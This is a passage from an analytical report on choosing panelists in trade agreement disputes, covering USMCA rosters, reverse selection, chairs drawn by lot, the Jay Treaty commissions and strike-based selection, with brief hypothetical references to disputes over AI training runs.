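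Lester and colleagues also noticed that a government could obstruct more subtly by proposing only one person for its part of a list, someone it knows the other side will not accept. If the rules then require the complainant to choose from that part of the list, the complainant must accept that person or wait. Treaties can reduce this risk by requiring several names from each side or by letting the complainant turn to another list.

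### What happened under the USMCA

The USMCA took effect on 1 July 2020, and within a week the governments had published a roster of 30 people. Falls calls this a remarkable success, and compared with NAFTA's record it is. But all three governments named people without being forced to, so the quick start does not show that the default rule works. The threat of a roster of other governments' nominees may have encouraged them, or they may have wanted to start the new agreement well. Brookings gives much of the credit to officials who had prepared the roster and the procedural rules before the agreement began.

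Rosters had also worked elsewhere under weaker rules. The EU agreed on rosters with South Korea and with its southern African partners, and the United States agreed on one with Central America and the Dominican Republic. All of these agreements relied to some extent on the parties' good faith. The risk is greatest when an agreement combines consensus, short terms and peremptory challenges, as NAFTA did and as Canada's agreement with Costa Rica still did when Falls wrote.

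The USMCA kept the peremptory challenge, which lets a party reject a nominee from outside the roster without giving a reason. Falls thinks this gives a respondent a reason to ignore the roster. If the respondent proposes an outsider, the complainant must accept that person or challenge the choice and wait longer, and delay hurts the complainant more than the respondent. The United States was the respondent in two of the first three USMCA cases, one brought by Canada over US tariffs on solar products and the other by Mexico and Canada over US rules on which cars count as North American. Both times the United States appointed people who were not on the roster, and both panels were late.

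Three cases are too few to show that the outsiders caused the delays. In the third, an American complaint about Canada's dairy quotas, every panelist came from the roster and the panel was still six days late. The panel in the solar dispute was 11 days late. The panel in the car dispute was 35 days late, but that dispute involved three governments, which might have delayed the panel no matter who the candidates were.

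USMCA panels have since ruled on more disputes. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review* notes that in December 2024 a panel found against Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn, and that Mexico removed its ban. Brookings counted four completed disputes in the agreement's first five years, compared with three in 25 years of NAFTA. It says the panels formed "fairly expeditiously", though it gives no dates. That assessment comes from someone who helped write the rules, but the count of disputes supports it.

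Even when a panel forms on time, the losing government may not comply. The United States lost the dispute over cars, and in March 2026 the governments had still not resolved it. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement still runs until July 2036 and its dispute procedures still apply, with further reviews every year. But a government that cannot block a panel can still threaten to leave the treaty, and the yearly reviews will give the three governments regular occasions to discuss its future.

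### How long panels take to form

Falls compared how long panels took to form with how long trade agreements allow. The table includes the sugar dispute for comparison, with dates from the ICSID award.

| Dispute | Time allowed | Time taken | Roster at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA: Canadian agricultural tariffs | 30 days | About 6 months | None formally in place |
| NAFTA: American duties on brooms | 30 days | About 6 months | None formally in place |
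| NAFTA: cross-border trucking | 30 days | Almost 17 months | None formally in place |
| NAFTA: sugar | 30 days | Never formed; Mexico retaliated after 16 months | Lapsed |
| Mexico–Northern Triangle: registration of medicines | 20 days | Almost 15 months | Panelists but no chairs |
| EU–South Korea: labour rights | 10 to 15 days | 6 to 7 months | Yes |
| EU–Ukraine: ban on wood exports | 10 to 15 days | 6 to 7 months | Yes |
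| EU–Southern African Customs Union: poultry | 25 days | Nearly 20 months | Yes |
| USMCA: Canadian dairy quotas | 35 days | 41 days | Yes |
| USMCA: American solar tariffs | 35 days | 46 days | Yes |
| USMCA: American rules on cars | 40 days | 75 days | Yes |

Every panel was late, which suggests both that governments obstruct and that negotiators set unrealistic time limits. Gantz doubted whether anyone could vet candidates in the 30 days NAFTA allowed, and there is more reason to doubt it for the EU's 10 or 15 days. The USMCA's limits look more realistic.

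The NAFTA disputes also show that blocking is hard to recognise while it is happening. The trucking panel took almost 17 months to form, slightly longer than Mexico waited before it retaliated over sugar. In December 2001, a Mexican official could not have told from the length of the delay alone whether the sugar panel would form late or never. The better evidence was what American officials had told Mexico, above all that the matter had gone to a political level.

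The best evidence that the repair helped comes from comparing NAFTA with the USMCA, which have the same member governments. The fastest NAFTA panels took about six months, while the slowest early USMCA panel took two and a half months. But other things had also changed, because the agreement was new and the WTO no longer had a working appeal body.

The EU's three disputes suggest that missing rosters don't explain every delay. All three had a roster, and the original panelists in the Korean and Ukrainian cases all came from one, yet the panels took months to form. In the dispute between Mexico and El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, the governments had a list of panelists but no list of chairs, and their agreement then allowed only a chair both sides accepted. Falls thinks the missing list probably caused the delay of almost 15 months, though the details of those appointments are not public.

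The 11 disputes in the table may be unusual, because others may never have been made public. Falls quotes the trade lawyer Amelia Porges, who observed that most regional agreements do not require governments to disclose even that they have asked for a panel. The table also cannot show whether governments would do better without a roster, as in Canada's and New Zealand's agreements with South Korea. Under those agreements, each side appoints a panelist and proposes several possible chairs, and if the respondent does not take part, the whole panel comes from the complainant's candidates. This method is attractively simple, but nearly all the known disputes arose under agreements with rosters, so there is little evidence for comparing the two. Falls's figures also do not include a CPTPP panel. New Zealand brought the first dispute between two CPTPP members, over Canadian dairy quotas, in May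 2022, shortly before he finished his survey.

### Why complainants do not use the default rules

Delays in the EU's disputes seem to have come mainly from complainants' reluctance to use their powers. CETA and similar agreements let a complainant ask for a draw after about ten days, but in practice complainants waited longer. According to Falls, NAFTA's governments never used the draw over the chair, although the United States and Canada had used a similar draw successfully under NAFTA's predecessor.

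Some of this patience is sensible, since talks may be going well or the other side may be looking for suitable panelists in good faith. A complainant that wants the respondent to obey the ruling may also prefer a chair both sides accept over one chosen by lot, even if reaching agreement takes longer.

Waiting for governments to agree on a chair can also be a mistake. In the poultry dispute, the agreement told the two panelists already in place to choose a chair within 20 days. The two sides decided instead that the panelists would suggest candidates and invite comments, which gave each side a greater say. The EU accepted the panelists' candidate but the southern African side did not, and the EU eventually asked for a draw, so neither side got the influence it had wanted. Falls calculates that following the agreement would have produced a chair five weeks earlier. He advises governments that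 depart from the rules to do so in writing, for one dispute only and within narrow limits, so that nobody can treat the exception as a precedent.

Five weeks is a small part of a delay of nearly 20 months. But a complainant known never to use its default rules also loses the chance to prompt a reluctant respondent to fill its own seat, as the EU's request did in the poultry dispute.

### Falls's proposals

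For older treaties, Falls recommends copying the recent EU agreements. The American agreements with Australia and South Korea are candidates, because he found no sign that either has a working roster. The United States invited applications for both rosters in 2012, but apparently nothing followed. It would be enough to add one sentence saying that if the roster is incomplete, empty seats will be filled by lot from the people either side has formally proposed. The governments might be able to do this through an agreed interpretation, without amending the treaty. Both would have to agree, though, and a government already facing a complaint may not want to.

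For new treaties, Falls prefers the USMCA's rules, except that he would make choosing from the roster compulsory. Respondents would then have no outsiders to challenge, as they do under the USMCA, but on the evidence so far this might save only days. The change also has a drawback that Falls does not discuss. It would have barred the chair in the solar dispute, whom Canada and the United States agreed on but who was not on the roster. It would be better to let the two sides appoint an outsider by agreement and to require the roster only when they disagree. That exception would be particularly useful in an AI agreement, where a dispute might depend on a technique that did not exist when the governments drew up their lists.

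An agreement between only two states would need another adjustment. Under the USMCA, a complainant whose opponent has named nobody to the roster can still look for a chair among the third country's nominees. If A and B were the only parties and B had named nobody, A would have chosen everyone on the roster. A could list some foreigners, as the blog post on the amended USMCA suggests for complainants in this position, but B could still object publicly that its accuser had chosen all the candidates.

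## Does reverse selection make panels more impartial?

A roster limits who may serve on a panel, but someone still has to choose among the names. In most agreements, each government picks a panelist it likes, often one of its own citizens. NAFTA and the USMCA are among the few that use reverse selection, in which each government picks citizens of the other country. Under Article 31.9 of the USMCA, which appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the two governments first agree on a chair, and each then picks two panelists this way. They can instead agree to a panel of three, with one pick each, and have done so in four of the five cases so far.

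### The reasoning behind the rule

Under the ordinary rule, a government that wants to win looks for the person most likely to agree with it, naturally starting with its own citizens. Reverse selection makes it choose from people who probably sympathise with its opponent, in the hope that the most favourable person it can find there will be fair-minded.

Whether reverse selection makes a panel more impartial depends on how much opinion varies within each country. Suppose every candidate has a score from −10 (certain to side with B) to +10 (certain to side with A). Under the ordinary rule, A might appoint one of its own citizens at +9 and B one of its own at −9. Under reverse selection, A must choose from B's citizens and B from A's. If B's citizens range from −9 to +2 and A's from −2 to +9, A can do no better than +2 and B no better than −2, so the two panelists will be close together. But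 if some of B's citizens score +8 and some of A's score −8, each side will pick one of those, and the panel will be nearly as partisan as under the ordinary rule. This invented example suggests that reverse selection helps least where each country has many people who think their own government is usually wrong.

Reverse selection can change panelists' loyalties without changing which nationalities sit on the panel. If each side would otherwise appoint its own citizens, a panel of five has two from each country under either rule. An American appointed by the United States has two possible reasons to favour it, citizenship and the appointment. An American appointed by Canada may feel some loyalty to both sides, and the two loyalties may partly cancel out.

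The rule may also make a loss easier to accept. If an American joins a ruling against the United States, Washington cannot easily blame the ruling on foreign bias. It can still complain that Canada hand-picked that American, but then it has to explain why the Canadian it chose agreed. The WTO removes such suspicions more simply by usually excluding citizens of the disputing states, but the panel may then have nobody who knows the losing country's laws and politics first-hand.

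### How the rule changes rosters

Reverse selection also changes what governments want from the roster, according to *The USMCA Chapter 31 Dispute Settlement Roster Is Set*, a post on the trade law site IELP Blog. Under the ordinary rule, a government mainly wants to keep people who are badly biased against it off the other side's list. Under reverse selection, it chooses panelists from the other side's citizens, so it needs some good ones on the roster, and the surest way to get them there is to put them on its own list.

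The governments seem to have proposed some of each other's citizens for the roster in 2020. The United States used one of its ten places for a Canadian, Julie Bédard, who also has French citizenship. Two Americans, Jennifer Hillman and Kathleen Claussen, were on the roster but not on the American list, so Canada or Mexico must have proposed them. The United States later appointed Bédard to the first panel on Canadian dairy quotas, and Canada appointed Hillman to one panel and Claussen to two.

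The blog's author wondered whether Canada and Mexico would ever choose an American whom the United States had put forward. Mexico did so in the dispute over cars, when it chose Ann Ryan Robertson. In the same dispute, the United States appointed two people from outside the roster. IELP Blog's *USMCA Panel Composition in Autos ROO Dispute Announced* identifies them as Donald McRae, a Canadian law professor who had sat on five WTO panels, and Jorge Miranda, a Mexican who had worked at the WTO's secretariat. Both had long records that the United States could study. A plausible explanation is that it did not much like the Canadians and Mexicans on the roster, most of whom their own governments had probably listed.

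The cars dispute was also the first with two complainants, as Canada joined the complaint Mexico had filed. When there are two complainants, the respondent chooses one citizen of each, and the complainants together choose two citizens of the respondent. The United States therefore picked a Canadian and a Mexican, while Canada and Mexico each picked an American. Each side thus has two citizens on the panel, even though one side has two governments. This formula works for a panel of five and two complainants, the most a USMCA dispute can have. An agreement with twenty members would need another formula, because a respondent facing six complainants could not choose a citizen of each without a very large panel.

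### The five USMCA panels

The table combines the results with the appointments in the Trade Agreements Secretariat's official list of cases, *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes*. As of May 2026, the only later panels on the list were for labour complaints about individual workplaces, under a separate procedure that normally draws its panelists by lot.

| Dispute | Complainant's choice | Respondent's choice | Chair | Result |
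|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dairy quotas, first case | United States: Julie Bédard (Canadian) | Canada: Mark Hansen (American) | Elbio Rosselli | United States won |
| American solar tariffs | Canada: Jennifer Hillman (American) | United States: Donald McRae (Canadian) | Mario Matus | Canada won |
| American rules on cars | Canada: Kathleen Claussen; Mexico: Ann Ryan Robertson (both American) | United States: Jorge Miranda (Mexican) and Donald McRae (Canadian) | Elbio Rosselli | Canada and Mexico won |
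| Canadian dairy quotas, second case | United States: Serge Fréchette (Canadian) | Canada: Kathleen Claussen (American) | Mateo Diego-Fernández | Canada won, with one dissent |
| Mexican restrictions on genetically modified corn | United States: Hugo Perezcano Díaz (Mexican) | Mexico: Jean Kalicki (American) | Christian Häberli | United States won |

Complainants won four of the five disputes. Brookings counts only four completed disputes because it treats the two dairy cases as one. All the panels except the second dairy panel were probably unanimous, since Brookings's review of the results mentions a dissent only in that panel's report. The contents page of the solar report, the USMCA panel's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells Safeguard Measure* (2022), also lists no separate opinion.

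If so, they are mildly encouraging. In a dispute between two governments, a panelist's home country and appointer are on opposite sides, so a panelist who votes for an outright winner votes against one of them. In the solar case, Hillman found against her own country, and McRae found against the government that had appointed him. In the cars case, two Americans found against the United States, and so did the Canadian and the Mexican that the United States had appointed. Neither nationality nor appointment can have decided all of these votes.

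In the second dairy case, the United States argued that the quotas Canada had changed after losing the first case still broke the agreement. According to USTR's *USMCA Panel Releases Canada Dairy Report* (2023), the panel split over Canada's exclusion of retailers and food service companies from the quotas, and over its use of past market shares to divide them. One panelist agreed with the United States that the exclusion broke the agreement. The USMCA forbids panelists to reveal who held which view, so this could have been the chair, or Fréchette siding with his appointer against his own country, or Claussen siding with her own country against her appointer. The only known split therefore cannot show which loyalty was stronger, or whether either mattered.

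### Why five panels cannot settle the question

These results cannot isolate the effect of reverse selection, because every USMCA panel of this kind used it. Nobody knows how the same cases would have gone if Canada had appointed a Canadian and the United States an American.

Some of the cases may also have been too one-sided to test anyone's impartiality. In the solar dispute, the United States could apply its tariffs to Canada only if Canadian imports made up a substantial share of the total and contributed importantly to the harm to American producers. The United States International Trade Commission had found that neither condition was met. The president imposed the tariffs on Canada anyway, without explaining why he rejected the agency's findings. An American panelist did not need unusual courage to reach the same conclusion as an American agency. Governments tend to bring cases they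 expect to win, and strong cases produce unanimous panels under almost any appointment rule.

Several other things could explain the results equally well. The pool of panelists was small. Rosselli chaired two of the five panels, and Claussen and McRae each sat on two. Many of these people had careers in trade law or arbitration, where a reputation for partisanship may hurt their chances of later appointments. The secrecy of individual votes may matter too. In the corn case, the United States won a draw to choose the chair, so it had picked two of the three panelists before it won the case. That makes it hard to credit the result to reverse selection, though it does not show that the panel was biased.

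The evidence on whether governments accept the rulings is also mixed. Canada, the United States and Mexico each changed a measure after losing a case, but the cars dispute was still unresolved more than three years after the United States lost it. That panel included two Americans, one of them from the American government's own list, and two panelists whom the United States had appointed. If reverse selection could make a ruling hard to dismiss, it should have done so there. The Brookings review, written by a former American negotiator, argues that governments comply when their domestic politics allow it, and that a credible ruling helps them do so. On that view, the choice of panelists can help only up to a point.

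### Do judges favour their own country or whoever appointed them?

Better evidence exists on the ordinary arrangement, in which any bias from a member's nationality and any bias from their appointment would favor the same state. Much of it comes from the International Court of Justice. A permanent judge may sit in a case that involves their own country, and a state in the case with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint a judge for that case.

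Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed judges' votes statistically and found strong evidence that judges favoured the states that appointed them. They also found judges favoured states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, looked at cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favoured their home or appointing states.

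The pattern extends beyond cases in which a judge's own country is a party. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to estimate the judges' positions relative to one another, then compared these with their home states' positions, estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their governments. This is awkward for any system that relies on a chair from a third country, because that country's outlook may be close to one side's.

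None of this shows whether reverse selection works. When a judge votes for their home state and that state also appointed them, the vote could reflect national loyalty, gratitude for the appointment, or a sincere legal opinion that led the state to choose them. Reverse selection separates loyalty from gratitude, so we need to know how strong each is by itself.

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tried to measure whether arbitrators come to favour a party because it appointed them, which they call the affiliation effect. They argue that past cases are a poor guide because parties do not choose arbitrators at random. A party looks for someone who already leans its way, which they call the selection effect, and in records of real cases this looks the same as the affiliation effect.

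They therefore ran an experiment on working arbitrators. As Puig describes it in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, each participant read a short description of an invented dispute and said how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them. The others had a "blind" appointment, so they did not know who had chosen them. Because the groups were random, differences in prior opinion could not explain a consistent gap between them. Among 266 participants, those who knew which party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party bear the costs.

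That is a large effect for a single line of information, and it counts against reverse selection. An American panelist still knows that Canada appointed her, so reverse selection keeps the one influence that this experiment isolated and relies on national loyalty to offset it.

The result has limits, though. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and they may be less swayed when deciding who broke the agreement. The participants also answered alone, and Puig acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how one person's bias affects a whole tribunal. A follow-up could assign each participant an appointer and a nationality independently, so that some imagine being appointed by their own government and others by its opponent. This would test reverse selection far more directly than studying another five trade disputes.

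Puig's remedy is to hide from arbitrators who appointed them. Florence Jaeger, who commented on his article, doubted that this would work for long, because arbitrators might guess their appointer once they heard the arguments. Under reverse selection they would know from the start, because nationality reveals who appointed them. When the USMCA governments announced the corn panel without saying who had chosen whom, IELP Blog's *The Fifth USMCA Panel* (2023) worked it out from the panelists' nationalities, since an American on the panel could only be Mexico's choice. Negotiators who want blind appointments would have to give up reverse selection, and the experiment gives them some reason to do so.

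### Should each side appoint anyone at all?

Some arbitrators would end party appointment. Jan Paulsson made the best-known case for this in a 2010 lecture, *Moral Hazard in International Dispute Resolution*. He argued that a party wants to win, so it has no good reason to use its appointment to find an impartial person. He said the two sides should choose every arbitrator together or leave the choice to a neutral institution.

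Albert Jan van den Berg, another leading arbitrator, reported in 2011 on about 150 decisions in investment arbitration, where companies bring claims against governments. He found dissenting opinions in 34, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing party had appointed. If appointment made no difference, the winning party's appointee should have dissented about as often.

Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg replied in 2013, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. They pointed out that although 34 decisions had dissents, more than three quarters of the decisions had none, so the losing side's appointee usually went along with the result. They also thought that parties trust a tribunal more when they have helped to choose it. Another defence of party appointment is that it guards against groupthink. Three people chosen by the same institution may share assumptions that none of them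 questions, whereas a party's appointee will at least make sure that the party's best argument is heard.

Van den Berg's figures are hard to explain without some kind of partisanship, but they cannot show which kind. An appointee known to share a party's reading of the law will dissent when that party loses, even without feeling any loyalty to it. Governments also have a stronger claim than companies to choose some of their judges, since a government that distrusts the panel can refuse to sign the treaty.

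Reverse selection is a compromise between these positions. Each government still appoints its own share of the panel, which should satisfy Brower and Rosenberg, but it has to choose from people it would not naturally favour. Paulsson's objection still applies, because each side chooses alone and wants to win. The USMCA's record does not show that the compromise reduces disagreement. There was one dissent in five panels, about the same rate as van den Berg found in investment arbitration, although with so few panels a single vote changes the rate a lot.

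### Where reverse selection would fail

Reverse selection depends on citizens being able to rule safely against their own government. In Canada, Mexico and the United States, a law professor or private lawyer who does so will probably face only criticism. In a country that punishes disloyalty, a panelist may vote for the home government no matter who made the appointment. If A is a free country and B is not, A will appoint a citizen of B who votes for B out of fear, while B can appoint a citizen of A who is free to vote for B too. B will then have enough votes to outvote the chair before the hearing begins. This is the main reason to doubt that the rule would suit an agreement between the United States and China.

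Keeping individual votes secret gives panelists some protection. Under the USMCA, neither a panelist's home government nor the appointing government officially learns how the panelist voted. But the protection disappears when the panel is unanimous, because everyone then knows that the citizen of the losing country joined the ruling. When a three-person panel splits, observers may correctly guess who voted which way, and a government with good intelligence services may find out.

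The rule also gives A a strong reason to appoint an exile from B or a well-known critic of B's government, and B would then dismiss the ruling as the work of a traitor. The USMCA does little to prevent this. Its panelists must be objective and independent of the governments, but they need only be citizens of the country, not residents, so someone who left decades ago still qualifies. A government cannot use a peremptory challenge against a roster member, and it cannot keep its critics off the roster indefinitely, because the USMCA does not require consensus on the names. The North American governments have shown restraint so far, perhaps because each expects to need the others' goodwill in the next dispute.

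In the data centre dispute, A would want a panelist from B who understood large training runs, but most such people would work for B's AI companies or government. The others might be academics who had never seen a data centre of that size. The rule would therefore make A choose between expertise and independence, unless the panel could rely on neutral technical experts. Under the USMCA, a panel can consult experts only if the disputing governments agree, which would give B another chance to obstruct.

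Finally, reverse selection does nothing to make a government choose panelists. NAFTA had the rule throughout the sugar dispute, but Mexico never got a panel. The nationality requirement can make an empty seat harder to fill, because anyone drawn from the roster must have the right citizenship. If the respondent neither chooses panelists nor takes part in the draw, the USMCA lets the complainant fill the two empty seats, but only with its own citizens from the roster.

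## What does choosing the chair by lot solve, and do other methods do better?

In the USMCA dispute over genetically modified corn, the United States won a draw to choose the chair and so picked two of the three panelists. The draw guaranteed a chair, but it also let one side choose the person most likely to have the deciding vote. Other treaties use lots to decide different things, and some arbitration agencies avoid chance almost entirely by letting each side strike names from a list.

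### What goes into the hat

The mildest version of choosing by lot is a draw among names that both governments have already approved. Article 171 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), the treaty on Britain's departure from the EU, provides for a list of 25 people. Each side proposes ten, and the two jointly propose five possible chairs. In a dispute, each side nominates two panelists from the list, and those four try to agree on one of the five chairs. If they have not agreed within 15 days of the request for a panel, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, to draw one of the five names. The Secretary-General must do so within five days. Both governments helped to propose all five candidates, so neither can easily call the result biased.

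The draw works only if the governments have agreed on the five names. If there is no list when the 15 days run out, the two sides have five days to nominate panelists and five more to propose a chair together. If they propose nobody, the Secretary-General has five days to suggest someone, whom either side can reject within another five. A side that rejects the suggestion, or never nominates its own panelists, can delay the panel until three months after the original request. The other side can then ask the Secretary-General to appoint the panel within 15 days. A government can therefore delay the panel by about three and a half months at most, but one that obstructs from the start can avoid the draw altogether.

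In another version, each side proposes its own candidates for the draw. South Korea's agreements with Canada and New Zealand use a similar method, with separate lists of possible chairs. Falls notes that under some agreements of this type, if the respondent appoints nobody, a draw among the complainant's candidates for chair also fills the respondent's seat. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States used the simplest form, in which each side proposed one person and they drew lots between the two.

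A draw can also decide which government chooses the chair. Under the United States' agreement with Oman, each government appoints one panelist and the two try to agree on a chair. If they fail, the government that wins a draw chooses alone. The corn panel got its chair in much the same way. This resembles a draw between one name from each side, except that nobody sees the names beforehand. It needs no list, which could lapse or cause arguments. Under the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, a draw can decide which outside official makes an appointment.

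All these draws settle disagreements over who chairs the panel, but they may leave other seats empty, as the gap in the Oman agreement shows.

### Why both sides should prefer a compromise

Suppose every possible chair has a position on a scale from 0 to 1. Government A wants a chair at 0 and government B wants one at 1. Each government's loss is the square of the distance between the chair and its ideal, so a very hostile chair is far worse for it than a mildly unfriendly one. A has proposed someone at 0.1 and B someone at 0.9, and one of the two will be chosen by lot.

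A loses 0.1², or 0.01, if its own candidate wins and 0.9², or 0.81, if B's candidate wins, for an average of 0.41. B's average loss is the same. With a chair at 0.5, each would lose only 0.25, so both should agree on that person before the draw.

The threat of the draw leaves A and B a wide range of chairs to agree on, from about 0.36 to about 0.64. A does better than the draw with any chair below about 0.64, and B does better with any chair above about 0.36.

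The argument depends on both governments disliking risk. If losses grew in proportion to distance, each side would expect to lose 0.5 from the draw and 0.5 from the compromise, and neither would have a reason to settle. A government with a case so weak that it expects to lose before any fair-minded chair might even prefer the draw, because drawing a sympathetic chair may be its only chance of winning.

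A delay before the draw can also give one side more bargaining power. Suppose the draw is two months away and B needs those two months to finish training its model. If the wait is worth more than 0.16 to B on the same scale, B will turn down a chair at 0.5, because that chair is only 0.16 better for B than the draw. A could offer someone closer to B, up to about 0.64. That would reduce B's loss to 0.13, which is 0.28 better than the draw. So B can use the threat of delay to get a friendlier chair even if the two sides then settle at once. If the wait is worth more than 0.28 to B, B will refuse every offer that A prefers to the draw, although A may offer more if the delay hurts it too. The obvious remedy is to hold the draw within days, as the EU and the United Kingdom agreed to do.

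A draw between each side's names also gives neither side a reason to propose a moderate. Whatever B does, A reduces its own expected loss by moving its candidate from 0.1 to 0, and B likewise gains by moving its candidate to 1. Each side then expects to lose 0.5. The greater risk should make both sides more eager to settle, but if they don't, they will have a worse chair.

### The Jay Treaty commissions

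Britain and the United States tried choosing the chair by lot in the 1790s, and it produced two partisan majorities. Judge Read, who dissented in the peace treaties case, treated the Jay Treaty as the beginning of modern arbitration. Schwarzenberger (1978), in *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations*, was more sceptical of the treaty's commissions and closely examined their members' conduct.

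The treaty created three commissions. One had to decide which river was the St Croix, which formed part of the border between the United States and British North America. Each government named one commissioner, and those two were to choose a third or, if they disagreed, draw one of two names by lot. They agreed on Egbert Benson, an American who was related to the British commissioner and had grown up in his family. The three then decided unanimously.

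The other two commissions dealt with money and had five members each. Britain and the United States each named two, and those four had to choose the fifth unanimously. If they could not agree, each side proposed one person and the four drew lots between the two. The treaty did not bar either side from proposing a foreigner, but both proposed only their own citizens, as the calculation would predict.

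The commission in Philadelphia heard British creditors' claims for debts that Americans had run up before the peace of 1783. John Guillemard, an Englishman, was chosen by lot, so Britain had three of the five members. The commission in London heard American claims over ships and cargoes that Britain had seized during its war with France. John Trumbull, an American painter who had been John Jay's secretary during the treaty negotiations, was chosen by lot, so the Americans had the majority.

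Members of both commissions soon disagreed about whether a majority could decide which claims their commission had the power to hear. In London the three Americans said it could, and the two British members objected. Lord Grenville, the British foreign secretary, told the British members to decide every question according to their consciences, and they gave way. In Philadelphia the British majority claimed the same power. The two Americans replied that they could withdraw from any case they considered outside the commission's authority.

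They could also stop all its work by staying away, because the treaty required the fifth member and at least one member from each side to be present. The Americans walked out in 1799. ECU Libraries' record of the proceedings, *Commissioners' office, 19th February, 1799*, lists all five members as present that day, so the final break came later in the year. Britain considered the walkout a breach of the treaty and retaliated by withdrawing its members from the London commission while more than 400 claims were still pending.

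The London commission did not meet again for two and a half years. In January 1802 the governments agreed that the United States would pay Britain $2,664,000 to settle the debt claims, and they closed the Philadelphia commission. The London commission resumed and finished in 1804. The American claims it settled came to $11,650,000.

Schwarzenberger thinks the legal views of commissioners on both sides followed their countries' interests, consciously or not, and that their positions hardened because each majority knew the draw had given it control. The American Secretary of State complained that Guillemard took part in private discussions with the two British members and arrived at meetings with his mind made up. The complaint came from the side that had lost the draw, but it fits how the Philadelphia commission divided.

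Identifying a river was easier than judging a large number of private debts, so the river commission's success may not be due only to Benson, whom both sides had accepted. The Americans might have walked out of the Philadelphia commission even if its fifth member had been neutral. The attendance rule did clearer damage, because without it the three remaining members could have carried on, though the United States might then have refused to pay.

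Luck also helped, because each country won one of the two draws. The draws were independent, so there was a 50% chance that one country would win both. The split result let Britain retaliate by suspending a commission that the Americans wanted to keep, which may have made a settlement easier to reach. A dispute over a single training run would probably involve only one draw, so there would be no second draw to offset the result.

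### Drawing a whole panel from a list

Luck matters even more when a draw fills all the seats. If three panelists are drawn from a list of 30 people, ten named by A, ten named by B and ten neutral, there are 4,060 possible panels. A's nominees hold exactly two seats in 900 of these and all three in 120, so A has a majority in 1,020, or 25%. B has the same chance, so about half of all draws give one side a majority. Only about a quarter produce a panel with one person from each group.

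If B named nobody, the list would contain only A's ten nominees and the ten neutrals, and A's chance of a majority would rise to 50%. If there were no neutrals either, A would be certain to control the panel. A respondent under CETA runs this kind of risk if it proposes no names.

When both sides have named people, drawing one panelist from each group removes this risk. Each government then always gets one of its own nominees and a neutral chair. Falls notes that CETA has separate rosters for panelists and chairs, which at least keeps the parties' ordinary nominees out of the draw for the chair. The Withdrawal Agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom goes further by letting each side pick its own panelists, so that only the chair may be drawn by lot.

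But someone has to decide who counts as neutral. If most of the ten neutrals come from B's allies, drawing one from each group will usually produce a chair who leans towards B. A's best protection is to insist that both sides approve the neutral names before any dispute arises, though B could then block the list by approving nobody.

### Striking names from a list

Governments can also reduce the role of luck by letting each side remove the candidates it most fears. If each side can remove only a fixed number, which was not the case with peremptory challenges under NAFTA, at least one candidate is always left.

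In alternate striking, the two sides take turns removing names from a list until one remains. Suppose the list has five people, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the earlier scale, and A wins a coin toss to go first. A strikes 0.9, the person furthest from its ideal. B strikes 0.1, A strikes 0.7 and B strikes 0.3, so the person at 0.5 becomes chair. The result is the same if B goes first, because A can always strike 0.7 and 0.9, and B can always strike 0.1 and 0.3. Neither side can therefore get a chair on its own side of 0.5.

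The table compares this with the draws. The positions in it are invented, but the ranking shows how much each method exposes the two sides to the risk of an extreme chair.

| Method | Possible chairs | Expected loss for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate striking from five names | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Draw among three people both sides have approved | 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Each side strikes one of the five names, then a draw among the rest | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.28 |
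| Draw among all five names | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Draw between one name from each side | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.41 |
| The winner of a draw chooses anyone it likes | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |

Striking does as well as a negotiated compromise here, without requiring the parties to agree on anyone. It lets each party exclude the candidates it likes least, but it cannot correct a list that leans one way. If the five candidates stood at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, A would remove the last two and B would remove the first two, leaving a chair at 0.7. A random draw from that list would also average 0.7.

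For the same reason, the parties should be careful about writing the list themselves. If A and B each named two partisans and an outside official named the fifth person, A and B would strike each other's nominees, and the official's nominee would become chair every time. That might be a good result, but the governments would in effect have let the official appoint the chair.

A respondent might also refuse to strike anyone. The treaty could give each side two days per strike and let the other side continue if it misses a turn. If B never took part, A would make all four strikes and keep its favourite. A softer rule would let A use only its own two strikes and then draw the chair by lot from the remaining three. B would then get a less hostile chair, but it would have less reason to take part.

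### Ranking and shortlisting

The two governments may sometimes want the same things in a chair, such as competence, availability and speed. Suppose the candidates are a judge, a professor, an engineer, a diplomat and a retired minister. Government A prefers them in that order. Government B's order is the same except that it puts the professor ahead of the judge.

If both sides strike honestly and A goes first, they remove the minister, the diplomat and the engineer. B then uses the last strike on the judge, and the professor becomes chair. But A can do better by striking the professor first, even though the professor is its second choice. Both sides then prefer the judge to the other remaining candidates, so the judge becomes chair. When preferences overlap, the outcome therefore depends on the order of turns and on knowing what the other side wants.

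Arbitration agencies often use strike-and-rank, in which both sides fill in their lists of candidates at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each side strikes just under half the names (two out of five) and ranks the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank becomes chair, and a random draw breaks ties. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) examines this method under the name veto-rank.

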